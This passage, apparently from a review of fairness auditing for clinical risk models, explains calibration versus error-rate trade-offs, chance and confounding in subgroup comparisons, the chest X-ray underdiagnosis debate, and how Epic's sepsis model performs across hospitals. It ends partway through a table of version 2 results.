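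Petersen and colleagues point out that calibrated scores can sometimes go with equal error rates, contrary to what people sometimes assume. With a prevalence of 31% in group B, setting a threshold 0.4 higher for that group would equalise both error rates without changing the calibrated probabilities. The drawback is that the hospital would flag patients in group A from a risk of 18% but patients in group B only from 28%. When prevalences differ and prediction is imperfect, calibration does rule out matching the full distribution of scores across groups among both ill and healthy patients at once.

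Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, put a size on the conflict. For a model that is calibrated over the whole population,

$$\delta_{\text{scores}} + \delta_{\text{outcomes}} = \text{MSE} \times \bigl[P(G=1 \mid Y=1) - P(G=1 \mid Y=0)\bigr]$$

The first term on the left is a weighted difference in scores between the groups among patients with the same outcome. The second is a weighted difference in outcomes among patients with the same score, which reflects miscalibration by group. On the right, MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions, and the bracket measures how much larger group 1's share is among ill patients than among healthy ones. An adjustment that leaves the MSE unchanged can only shift unfairness between the two terms on the left. Reducing the MSE by a third reduces their sum by a third. Because each term can be positive or negative,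 a small sum may contain two large differences that cancel.

### Matching the measure to the decision

A hospital can rarely equalise every measure across patient groups, so it has to decide which difference would do the most harm. Roy and colleagues discuss three uses of a model.

Discharge planners use a readmission score to arrange home nursing, early follow-up appointments and help with medication. If the model misses a high-risk patient, that patient goes home without this support, whereas a false alarm mostly wastes staff time. The missed-case rate (1 minus sensitivity) is therefore the measure to compare across groups.

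Missed cases are also the main concern in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Roy and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay before effective antibiotics lowered survival in septic shock by about 7.6% on average. But frequent false alarms lead nurses and doctors to ignore real ones, so the evaluator should compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. At the shared threshold, the model misses 11% of ill patients in group B and 20% in group A, so B looks better served, but the model also raises far more alarms for B's patients. One way to separate the two effects is to compare missed cases at the same false positive rate in each group. At a false positive rate of 26%, the model misses 20% of ill patients in both A and B, and 40% in C.

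In intensive care, doctors may use the predicted probability of death itself, for instance when they discuss with a family whether to continue aggressive treatment. If the model overestimates the risk for one group, doctors may limit treatment for that group's patients too readily, even if the AUROC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients, is the same in every group. Evaluations for this use should therefore measure calibration by group, including the error in the worst bin.

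These choices rest on judgments about harms, and a hospital could reasonably judge differently. A hospital with very few home nurses, for example, might care more about false alarms in readmission prediction, because each one takes a nurse away from somebody who needs one. For such scarce resources, Petersen and colleagues suggest also checking who gets selected. One possible standard is that a group's share of the flagged patients should match its share of the patients who later have the outcome. A well-calibrated model with equal AUROCs across groups can still fail this test.

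### Weaker ranking in health record models

*Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models* (Mazurenko, Hirsh and colleagues, 2024) compares models that predict which emergency patients will need help with problems such as housing, food or money within 30 days. The study recruited 1,101 adults at a hospital in Indianapolis that serves many low-income patients. One model used more than 100 features from the previous year's records, including diagnoses, visits, insurance, neighbourhood deprivation and social problems mentioned in notes. Another used only patients' answers to an English or Spanish questionnaire about five kinds of social need. Neither used race or ethnicity.

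The record-based model had an overall AUROC of 0.765, but its performance varied by group:

| Group | Patients | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | AUROC of questionnaire model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 347 | 0.766 | 70% | 30% | 0.659 |
| Black | 511 | 0.753 | 59% | 25% | 0.536 |
| Hispanic | 203 | 0.601 | 36% | 32% | 0.454 |

The model missed a need more often in Black patients than in white patients, but it also raised fewer false alarms among Black patients, and the two groups' AUROCs are close. This suggests that Black patients' scores are shifted downwards. The model missed almost two thirds of Hispanic patients with a need and raised slightly more false alarms for Hispanic patients than for white patients. For this group, the ranking itself is weak. With only 203 Hispanic patients, their AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.08 in either direction, but even the top of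 that range is well below the AUROC for white patients.

Even the model that used patients' own questionnaire answers ranked Hispanic patients no better than guessing. This may be partly because of how the team defined the outcome. They counted a patient as needing help only if there was a referral, appointment, order or note to that effect, so a patient whose problems nobody noticed counted as having no need. If staff overlooked needs more often in Hispanic patients, the model would look worse for them even if it identified their needs correctly. Mazurenko and colleagues also point out that many of the most important features, such as the number of diagnoses and types of medication, depend on access to care.

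The paper's reported predictive values fit a population in which about half the patients had a need, but only 41% of the whole sample did. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are safer to compare because they do not depend directly on the proportion of patients with a need.

Ranking differences can also be much smaller. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on the records of 987,693 US veterans, of whom 1,300 had pancreatic cancer. For predicting cancer within a year, the AUROC was 0.901 for white patients and 0.870 for Black patients. The paper plausibly attributes the gap to the larger number of white patients in the data, but does not test this explanation.

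### Similar ranking but different error rates

UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, uses a model to find patients who might benefit from a care manager. It predicts unplanned hospital admissions and emergency visits over the next 12 months. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, evaluated it on 114,311 patients, with a threshold of 60 that they had chosen to suit the capacity of the outreach staff. They divided patients by race and ethnicity, by gender, and by the Healthy Places Index, which rates living conditions in Californian neighbourhoods. These are some of the results for hospital admission:

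| Group | Admitted | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.4% | 0.781 | 39% | 7% | 20% |
| Black | 8.9% | 0.792 | 51% | 10% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 0.757 | 35% | 5% | 25% |
| Least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods | 6.9% | 0.769 | 46% | 10% | 26% |
| Healthiest quarter | 3.0% | 0.765 | 27% | 4% | 18% |

The AUROC barely differs between the least healthy and healthiest neighbourhoods, but sensitivity differs by 19 percentage points. If we consider only missed cases, the model works better for people in poorer conditions, and better for Black patients than for white patients.

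Gupta and colleagues fitted the calibration regression with an extra term for each group, which shows whether patients with the same score have different outcomes. At the same score, the odds of admission were about 14% higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients, and about 19% higher in the least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods than in the healthiest. The slopes also differed by race and ethnicity, so the gaps between racial and ethnic groups vary with the score. The model therefore underestimates risk for these groups relative to the others, even though it finds a larger share of the Black patients who go on to be admitted. Both can be true because admission is twice as common among Black patients as among white patients, so more of them have high scores.

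The relative comparison matters because the absolute predictions were far too high for everyone. The developers had trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without an admission or emergency visit, although under 7% of patients actually had one. This alone would turn a true risk of 10% into a prediction of about 60%. Because the predictions were slightly less inflated for Black and Hispanic patients, Gupta and colleagues say the model was slightly better calibrated for these groups. That is correct in absolute terms, but patients compete for care managers with other patients whose predictions are also inflated. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) defines an absolute calibration error, which compares outcomes with predictions, and a relative one, which compares a group's outcomes with those of the whole population at the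 same predicted risk.

The published rates also allow a rough check of who gets selected. White patients made up about 57% of those admitted to hospital but 64% of those above the threshold. For Hispanic patients the shares were 15% and 12%, and for Black patients 10% and 9%. By this standard the model somewhat favours white patients, although its sensitivity is lower for them than for Black patients. The hospital kept its threshold, and staff make the final decision about whom to contact.

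The audit in *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (Najafi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is less complete. Najafi and colleagues built a model from diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results, prescriptions and demographic data, and tested it on 85,040 hospital stays not used in training. The overall AUROC was 0.741. By race, it ranged from 0.727 for white patients to 0.777 for Asian patients, and was slightly higher still for patients whose race was other or unknown. By insurance, it was 0.711 for Medicare, 0.750 for Medicaid and 0.754 for everyone else. Najafi and colleagues call this broadly stable. Some of the gaps are larger than chance would explain, but the model did not rank Black, Hispanic or Medicaid patients less accurately than others.

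Age made a much larger difference. The AUROC fell steadily from 0.792 for patients under 40 to 0.668 for those 85 or older. This decline probably explains the low AUROC for Medicare patients. Najafi and colleagues suggest that readmission in the oldest patients depends on factors that the structured record only partly captures.

The audit also states that error rates at a single threshold differ between groups, and that the model detects the smallest share of readmissions in the oldest patients. We would expect unequal error rates here, because the readmission rate was 25.8% for Medicaid patients and 18.1% for those with neither Medicaid nor Medicare, and the model receives insurance type and race as inputs. It can learn that Medicaid patients return more often and give them higher scores, which helps calibration but also raises the sensitivity and false positive rate for that group. The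 audit gives AUROCs for every group but no sensitivities or false positive rates, so a discharge planner could not use it to find out how many Medicaid patients the model would miss.

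## Separating real differences from chance and confounding

A difference in error rates between two groups may come entirely from chance or confounding. Each error rate is estimated from a limited number of patients, so some of the difference is due to chance. The groups may also differ in age or attend different hospitals. Evaluators should check for both before looking for a cause inside the model.

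### Why the best and worst groups always differ

Evaluators often report the gap between the best and the worst group. If $\hat m_j$ is the sensitivity (or any other measure) in group $j$, the gap is

$$\hat\Delta = \max_j \hat m_j - \min_j \hat m_j$$

The gap between the highest and lowest group figures is positive unless every group has exactly the same figure. Even when a model performs equally well for all groups, chance raises some groups' figures in a sample and lowers others', which creates a gap. The average size of this gap grows with the number of groups. If each group's figure has a standard error of 3 percentage points, chance alone produces an average gap of 3.4 points between two groups, 6.2 among four and 8.5 among eight.

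Small groups make this much worse. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) mainly studies the internal representations of a health record model, but it also tests how well the model predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. It reports AUROC by race for 5,000 eICU patients, but not sensitivity or false positive rates, so the last two columns below assume that the true values are 80% and 20% in every group.

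| Group | Patients | Deaths | AUROC | 95% margin, sensitivity | 95% margin, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,811 | 206 | 0.875 | ±5 points | ±1 point |
| Black | 568 | 28 | 0.913 | ±15 points | ±3 points |
| Hispanic | 210 | 10 | 0.861 | ±25 points | ±6 points |

The 95% margin of error for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ patients is about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For sensitivity, $n$ is the number of patients who died, which is only 10 of the 210 Hispanic patients. For the false positive rate, $n$ is the number who survived, which is much larger, so those margins are much narrower.

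In a group with 10 deaths, a model whose true sensitivity is 80% will identify six or fewer in 12% of samples and all ten in 11%. Chance alone could therefore make the same model look discriminatory or perfect. Across the three groups, the average gap in sensitivity would be about 14 points even though the true gap is zero.

The AUROCs in the table differ by up to 0.052. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.08 on average at these group sizes, according to the standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC. The table therefore gives no reason to think that the model ranks Hispanic patients less accurately, but it can't rule out a large difference. Sainsbury and colleagues likewise warn that there are too few deaths to draw strong conclusions about equity.

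### Estimating the chance gap by resampling patients

Simple formulas stop working when patients contribute several images each. An evaluator can instead estimate the chance gap by resampling the test data, a technique known as the bootstrap. Lotfinia and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. Draw patients at random from the test set until there are as many as in the original. The same patient can come up more than once, and each brings all of their images.
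2. Compute the measure in each group, and subtract that group's value in the full test set. The remainder is the group's deviation due to sampling.
3. Subtract the smallest deviation from the largest to get a gap that is due to chance alone.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times.

The average of the 1,000 gaps is the gap expected by chance. The p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the observed gap $\hat\Delta$, with 1 added to both the number of such gaps and the total so that it is never zero. If 4 of the 1,000 are that large, $p = 5/1{,}001$, or about 0.005.

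The subtraction in the second step is easy to overlook. Without it, the resampled gaps would include any real difference between the groups, so the observed gap would never look unusual.

Sampling should also be by patient rather than by image. The MIMIC-CXR test set contains 44,636 images of 11,179 patients, about four each. An old scar may cause a false alarm on every X-ray of the same patient, and ten such images are much weaker evidence than false alarms on ten different patients.

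Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any remaining difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test at the 5% level should then find a "significant" difference about 5% of the time. When they treated every image as independent, the test found one 52% of the time for false positive rates, 21% for sensitivity and 13% for AUROC. When they treated patients as the unit, the figures were 5%, 7% and 6%.

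### How large a difference the data could reveal

A non-significant result may mean that the groups are alike or that there were too few patients to tell. The minimum detectable difference helps to distinguish these. It is the smallest true difference that a test would have a good chance, conventionally 80%, of detecting. That chance is the test's power. For a rate near $p$ in two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ patients, and a 5% significance level, it is about

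$$2.8\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

In the eICU example, the minimum detectable difference in sensitivity is about 23 percentage points between Black and white patients and 36 points between Hispanic and white patients. The test would be likely to detect a difference for Hispanic patients only if the model missed more than half of the deaths among them. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,000 deaths in each group, or around 19,000 intensive care stays per group at eICU's death rate of 5.3%.

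Roy and colleagues tested how well this kind of calculation predicts what an audit finds. They ran KAISEN, their audit procedure, on synthetic patients, which let them build in the differences. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, with 15 attributes such as race, income and housing, and repeated the simulation three times. The model never received the attributes, but some of its clinical inputs correlated with them.

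The size of a difference was a fairly poor guide to whether it was significant. When patients were divided by race, the equalized-odds difference averaged 0.27 and was significant in 11 of the 16 diseases. When they were divided by food security, it averaged only 0.19 but was significant in all 16. Race reached significance less often because its smallest group had only about nine patients with the disease, while the smallest food-security group had 123. Across the 15 attributes, the rank correlation between the size of the difference and the number of significant results was 0.56. It rose to 0.78 when Roy and colleagues divided each difference by its minimum detectable value.

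The age results show why the minimum detectable difference should be reported with every result. The difference between age groups was 0.11 and not significant for any disease, but the minimum detectable difference was 0.33, so the audit could not have shown that the model was free of age differences. The largest differences, at 0.70, were between groups defined by race and insurance together. The smallest of these groups had about three ill patients, and the team did not test the differences for significance.

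The minimum detectable difference is only a rough guide. The difference by disability was barely half the calculated minimum, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases, probably because Roy and colleagues calculated the minimum from ill patients only. An equalized-odds difference can also come from false positive rates, which are calculated from many more patients.

### Testing many groups at once

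A test at the 5% significance level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If an evaluator makes 20 independent comparisons and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. An audit can easily reach 20 comparisons, for example by testing five patient attributes on four measures.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which both Lotfinia and colleagues and Roy and colleagues use, limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones. Suppose that five comparisons give these p-values:

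| Attribute | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Insurance | 0.013 | 0.02 |
| Language | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| Sex | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| Care setting | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The evaluator sorts the p-values and gives the $i$-th smallest of $m$ a limit of $0.05 \times i/m$. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant, and so does every smaller one. Here, the differences by race, insurance and language are significant. The difference by sex would also have been significant without the correction.

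A correction for multiple comparisons works only if it covers every comparison the evaluator made. Someone who tries 40 groups and reports the five most striking has to correct for all 40. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect, which is another reason to choose a few main comparisons in advance.

### Confounding by hospital and age

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove confounding. Suppose a model has a false positive rate of 10% in one hospital and 40% in another, perhaps because the second uses more portable X-ray machines. Within each hospital, the rate is the same for groups A and B. But 80% of group A's healthy patients attend the first hospital, and 80% of group B's attend the second, so the overall false positive rate is 16% for group A and 34% for group B.

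| | First hospital | Second hospital | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 40% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16% |
| Group B | 10% | 40% | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34% |

The pooled rates differ by 18 points even though the rates within each hospital are equal. With a million patients, the gap would still be 18 points, and its p-value would be tiny.

Race and ethnicity are confounded with location in the pooled chest X-ray test set of Lotfinia and colleagues. All 552 Hispanic patients come from Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients come from Stanford. Among images without pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), one of their models falsely flagged the condition in 34% of those from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. Chance would explain a gap of only about 3 points, but the comparison is still largely between Stanford and Boston.

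Evaluators usually address confounding by comparing groups within strata, which are sets of patients who share the confounding attribute, such as patients of one hospital or one age band. They can then average the gaps over the strata. Each stratum is smaller than the whole sample, so the gap expected by chance and the minimum detectable difference are both larger. If a difference loses significance within strata, confounding may have caused the original difference, or the strata may be too small to detect it, and the evaluator needs to check which.

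Stratifying by hospital also changes the question from how often each group receives false alarms to whether the model treats the groups differently within a hospital. In the two-hospital example, the pooled figures correctly show that group B's healthy patients receive twice as many false alarms, while the figures for each hospital show that the model treats both groups alike there. If poorer patients attend the second hospital because they are poor, the pooled gap is a consequence of their poverty, even though fixing it means changing the hospital's equipment or threshold.

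### The dispute over missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, both separately and combined. The three datasets contain 707,626 images in total. They focused on the label "no finding", which means an image shows none of the listed diseases. Their underdiagnosis rate is the share, among images with at least one disease, that the model labels "no finding". These are missed cases, but the paper calls this a false positive rate because "no finding" is the positive label.

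Only MIMIC-CXR had race and insurance data at the time. In that dataset, the model missed disease more often in Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients, as well as in women and patients under 20. Some combinations of these groups had even higher rates of missed disease. For example, the rate was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. The groups with the most missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was selectively calling these patients healthy, since random errors would have increased both missed diagnoses and false alarms. A downward shift in the model's disease scores for these groups would also produce this pattern.

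Their confidence intervals did not rule out chance. The team trained each model five times from different random starting points and tested all five versions on the same patients, so the intervals reflect variation in training but not in which patients were in the test set. Lotfinia and colleagues later checked whether chance could explain the differences between groups defined by race and sex in MIMIC-CXR. Underdiagnosis rates differed by 12.2 points, which is too large a difference to be chance, since only about 3.6 points would be expected by chance after allowing for repeated images.

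*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) later found a similar pattern in a newer kind of model, which learns from images and text together. In MIMIC, the underdiagnosis rate differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease again tended to have fewer false alarms.

#### The objection about prevalence and labels

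Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study's results could not distinguish biased models from biased data. They did not argue that the models were fair.

First, disease rates differ between the groups. In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 had "no finding", compared with 9% of Asian and Black women over 40. Among women under 40, the figures were 15% for white women, 14% for Asian women and 21% for Black women. Such differences alone can make error rates unequal, as Pfohl and colleagues also showed. Bernhardt and colleagues note that developers can correct for them, for example by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds, because a given appearance on the X-ray still indicates the same disease in every group.

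The second, more serious reason is that doctors may overlook disease more often in some groups. If so, more ill patients in those groups will be labeled "no finding", and the same appearance will have different labels in different groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split their data at random, so the test labels would contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. The only reliable solution may be to relabel the images.

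Suppose that 200 of a group's 1,000 patients are ill, but doctors missed 50 of them, so the data label those 50 as healthy. A model that has learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes matches every label and appears to make no errors. A perfect model classifies all 200 as ill, and the evaluator counts the 50 missed patients as false alarms. Its false alarm rate is 5.9% (50 of the 850 patients labelled healthy), so it scores worse than the model that repeats the doctors' mistakes.

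The perfect model in this example appears to raise extra false alarms, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in the underserved groups. Testing a fair model on biased labels would therefore not, by itself, produce their result. The result could come from a model that had learned the bias or from different disease rates.

The labels are also noisy. Software rather than radiologists produced them from the written X-ray reports. When researchers compared some of CheXpert's automatic labels with radiologists' annotations, the F1 score for "no finding" was 0.76. (F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Such errors matter most in small groups. In a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made a related argument about confounding.

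Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to the objection, but they had already addressed both disease rates and labels in their original paper. They argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ. If a model misses more disease in Black patients because the disease is rarer among them, those patients are still at a disadvantage. They also accepted that clinical records are not an unbiased truth and that the model may be amplifying errors already in them, and they called for audits of the labelling software in each group.

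The two sides are partly answering different questions. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues have a strong case on whether ill patients go untreated, which matters regardless of the cause. But their case depends on the labels correctly identifying who is ill, and a hospital needs to know the cause to choose a remedy.

#### Comparing patients of the same hospital and age

Lotfinia and colleagues addressed chance and confounding more directly. They set the threshold of each of their 117 models to give 80% sensitivity on separate validation images. They then compared racial groups within each of the two hospitals that record race, and they resampled patients throughout.

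| | Boston, AUROC | Boston, false positive rate | Stanford, AUROC | Stanford, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap between racial groups | 0.060 | 11.8 points | 0.034 | 5.9 points |
| Median gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 3.8 points | 0.033 | 2.9 points |
| Models with a significant gap | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 |

When the team pooled all the hospitals, the median gap in false positive rates was 21 points, so differences between hospitals probably accounted for much of it. They did not account for all of it, since the average gap was still significant in 88 models when the team held hospital, age band and X-ray view (front to back or back to front) fixed together.

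In Boston, Hispanic patients had the fewest false positives in 89 of the 117 models and the lowest sensitivity in 61. Among patients under 40, the typical model detected 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients' images and 70% of those in white patients' images. The difference runs in the same direction as the 2021 result for Hispanic patients, and neither age nor hospital explains it. However, no single model had a statistically significant racial difference in sensitivity within either hospital, and because all 117 models were tested on the same patients, their results are not independent evidence.

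Retraining the encoder did not remove the gaps in false positive rates. The team trained 22 more encoders, some on equal numbers of images from each racial group, and got much the same result. Even an untrained encoder with random weights produced significant average gaps within hospitals for all 13 findings. The gaps therefore do not depend on what an encoder learns about patients during its own training.

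The AUROC results are less conclusive than the zeros suggest. In Boston, a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant, even before correction for multiple tests. The median observed gap there was 0.060, almost the same as the 0.059 in the pooled data, where 40 models had significant gaps. The main difference was the amount of data. At Stanford, by contrast, the observed gap was no larger than chance would produce.

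The team also tested the power of their method by shuffling the labels and then adding noise to the scores of the smallest racial group. The test detected the resulting AUROC gap 64% of the time when the median gap was 0.078, but only 25% of the time when it was 0.042. Holding hospital, age and view fixed together raised the typical gap needed for significance to 0.143, and most resamples were unusable because some group had no images with the finding or none without it. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that ranking is equal across groups, and recommend testing for this in larger cohorts with a margin fixed in advance.

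Insurance gave a different result. Within hospitals, the average AUROC gap between Medicare, Medicaid and private patients was significant in 59 of the 117 models, but within age bands it was significant in none. The number of models with significant gaps in false positive rates fell from 116 to 18. Age is a plausible explanation because Medicare patients are much older, but lower statistical power also contributed. The median gap in false positive rates fell from 8.9 to 6.3 points, while the gap expected by chance rose from 2.0 to 5.4.

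This does not overturn the 2021 result for Medicaid. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left Medicare out of their comparison because of age, whereas the newer study measured the gap across all three kinds of insurance. The newer study also used labels that software extracted from X-ray reports, so the objection about biased labels remains unanswered.

### When an audit examines the wrong variables

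A test for the cause of a difference between groups can also fail without any sign. KAISEN includes a diagnostic that tries to distinguish a model's reliance on misleading inputs from less accurate outcome labels in one group. To test for misleading inputs, it replaces selected inputs of the disadvantaged group with values typical of a reference group and measures how much the predictions change. To test for less accurate labels, it measures how much larger the gap between predictions and outcomes is in the disadvantaged group than in other patients. It compares both measurements with those from simulated patients with no built-in disparity.

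When Roy and colleagues gave the diagnostic the right inputs to replace, it identified the situation correctly in all 144 cases. They then gave it unrelated inputs to replace in 48 cases where the model was relying on misleading ones, and it identified none of them correctly. It reported no material disparity in 36 of these cases and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, which would lead an investigator to check the hospital's records when the fault was in the model. Nothing in the output distinguished these results from correct ones.

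It also failed when both causes were present, because it can return only one answer. In the 48 such cases, it identified the model as the cause 21 times and the labels 27 times.

These failure rates apply to simulated patients and one diagnostic, but the problem is probably worse with real data, where nobody knows the right inputs. A hospital might conclude that its X-ray model is sound because the predictions barely change when staff alter a patient's recorded age and sex, even though the model is responding to the type of X-ray machine. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators choose the inputs before the audit, justify the choice from medical knowledge, and report it with the result.

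## Comparing the same model across hospitals and care settings

An audit at one hospital measures a model's performance only at that hospital. At another, the same model may rank patients by risk less accurately, raise more false alarms or miss more disease, because hospitals differ in whom they treat, what they test for and how they record illness. People of different incomes and ethnicities also tend to use different hospitals, so some of the differences in performance between groups come from differences between hospitals.

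### What changes from one hospital to another

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Let $X$ be a patient's recorded data and $Y$ the recorded outcome.

The simplest kind of shift between hospitals is a change in patient mix, called covariate shift. The hospitals see different patients, but patients with the same data have the same risk at either hospital, so $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. For example, a cancer centre sees more patients with fever after chemotherapy than a community hospital does. If a model is poor at ranking these patients by risk, its overall AUROC will be lower at the cancer centre.

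In a prevalence shift, also called label shift, the condition becomes more or less common but looks the same in those who have it. $P(Y)$ changes, but $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. For example, more patients have pneumonia during a flu outbreak, but their pneumonia looks much the same as it would at any other time.

Two identical patients can have different records because hospitals test and code differently. One emergency department might measure lactate, a blood marker that rises in severe infection, in everyone with a fever, while another might measure it only when a doctor suspects sepsis. The presence of a lactate result is then a much stronger warning sign in the second department than in the first. The probability of the outcome given the record, $P(Y \mid X)$, therefore differs between the departments even though the biology is the same.

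Finally, hospitals may define the recorded outcome differently. If one hospital counts every stay with a sepsis billing code as a case and another requires evidence of organ failure, the same prediction for the same patient can be right at one and wrong at the other.

### How prevalence changes what an alert means

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in two hospitals, each with 1,000 patients.

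| Share with the condition | Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 160 of 320, or 50% |
| 5% | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 40 of 230, or 17% |

Half of the alerts are right in the first hospital and about one in six in the second. Chouldechova's formula, rearranged, gives the PPV at any prevalence $p$:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + \text{FPR} \times (1-p)}$$

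Nurses in the second hospital will meet nearly five false alarms for every real case.

The predicted probabilities also become too high. The odds of having the condition are 0.25 in the first hospital and 0.053 in the second, so a patient's odds at any given score are about a fifth as high in the second. A score that meant a 50% risk in the first hospital means a 17% risk in the second. Multiplying all the predicted odds by that factor corrects them, provided that only prevalence differs. A pure prevalence shift doesn't change the AUROC, so if the AUROC differs between hospitals by more than chance, something else must differ too.

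### The first Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, which sells health record software to many US hospitals and offers prediction models with it. The sepsis model scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression with the same weights at every hospital, so researchers can compare how the same model performs in different settings.

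Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three independent studies covering 922,754 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.65.

The first of these studies, from the University of Michigan in 2021, covered 38,455 hospital stays, 6.6% of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, its sensitivity was 33% and its false positive rate was 17%. It raised an alert in about 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

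Epic's figures differ from Michigan's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, which used only billing codes, was imprecise.

A second Michigan study, published in 2024, covered 77,582 stays and found almost the same AUROC, 0.62. At the same threshold, sensitivity was slightly higher, at 38%, but the PPV was only 8%. Sepsis was less common in this cohort, at 4.9%. Using that rate in the formula above, with the 2021 error rates, lowers the PPV from 12% to 9%, so lower prevalence could explain most of the drop.

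The researchers in the 2024 study also suspected that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' own suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Version 1, for example, used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often start antibiotics because they already suspect a serious infection. When the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began, the AUROC fell to 0.47, no better than guessing. A model that relies on doctors' orders in this way will depend heavily on how doctors at each hospital practice.

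#### Variation across nine hospitals

A study published in 2023 compared version 1 across nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital from its authors:

| Hospital | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
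| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

With so many encounters, chance accounts for very little of this spread. According to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. Such a change in patient mix would fit the falling AUROC better than a change in prevalence alone.

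The evidence for this explanation is limited because the comparison has only nine hospitals, even though it covers 800,000 encounters. The correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC in the table is about −0.8, but only −0.2 without hospitals A and B. Anything else those two hospitals have in common, such as their testing habits, could equally explain the correlation.

### The locally trained version

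Epic released version 2 in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and hospitals can train it further on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

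Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. For each system, they chose the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity. The last column is calculated from the study's other figures.

| Health system | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Alerts that are right | Encounters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
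| Michigan | 32,642 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | about 19% |
| Oregon | 36,211 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | about 15% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 54,420 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | about 8% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 103,818 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | about 5% |

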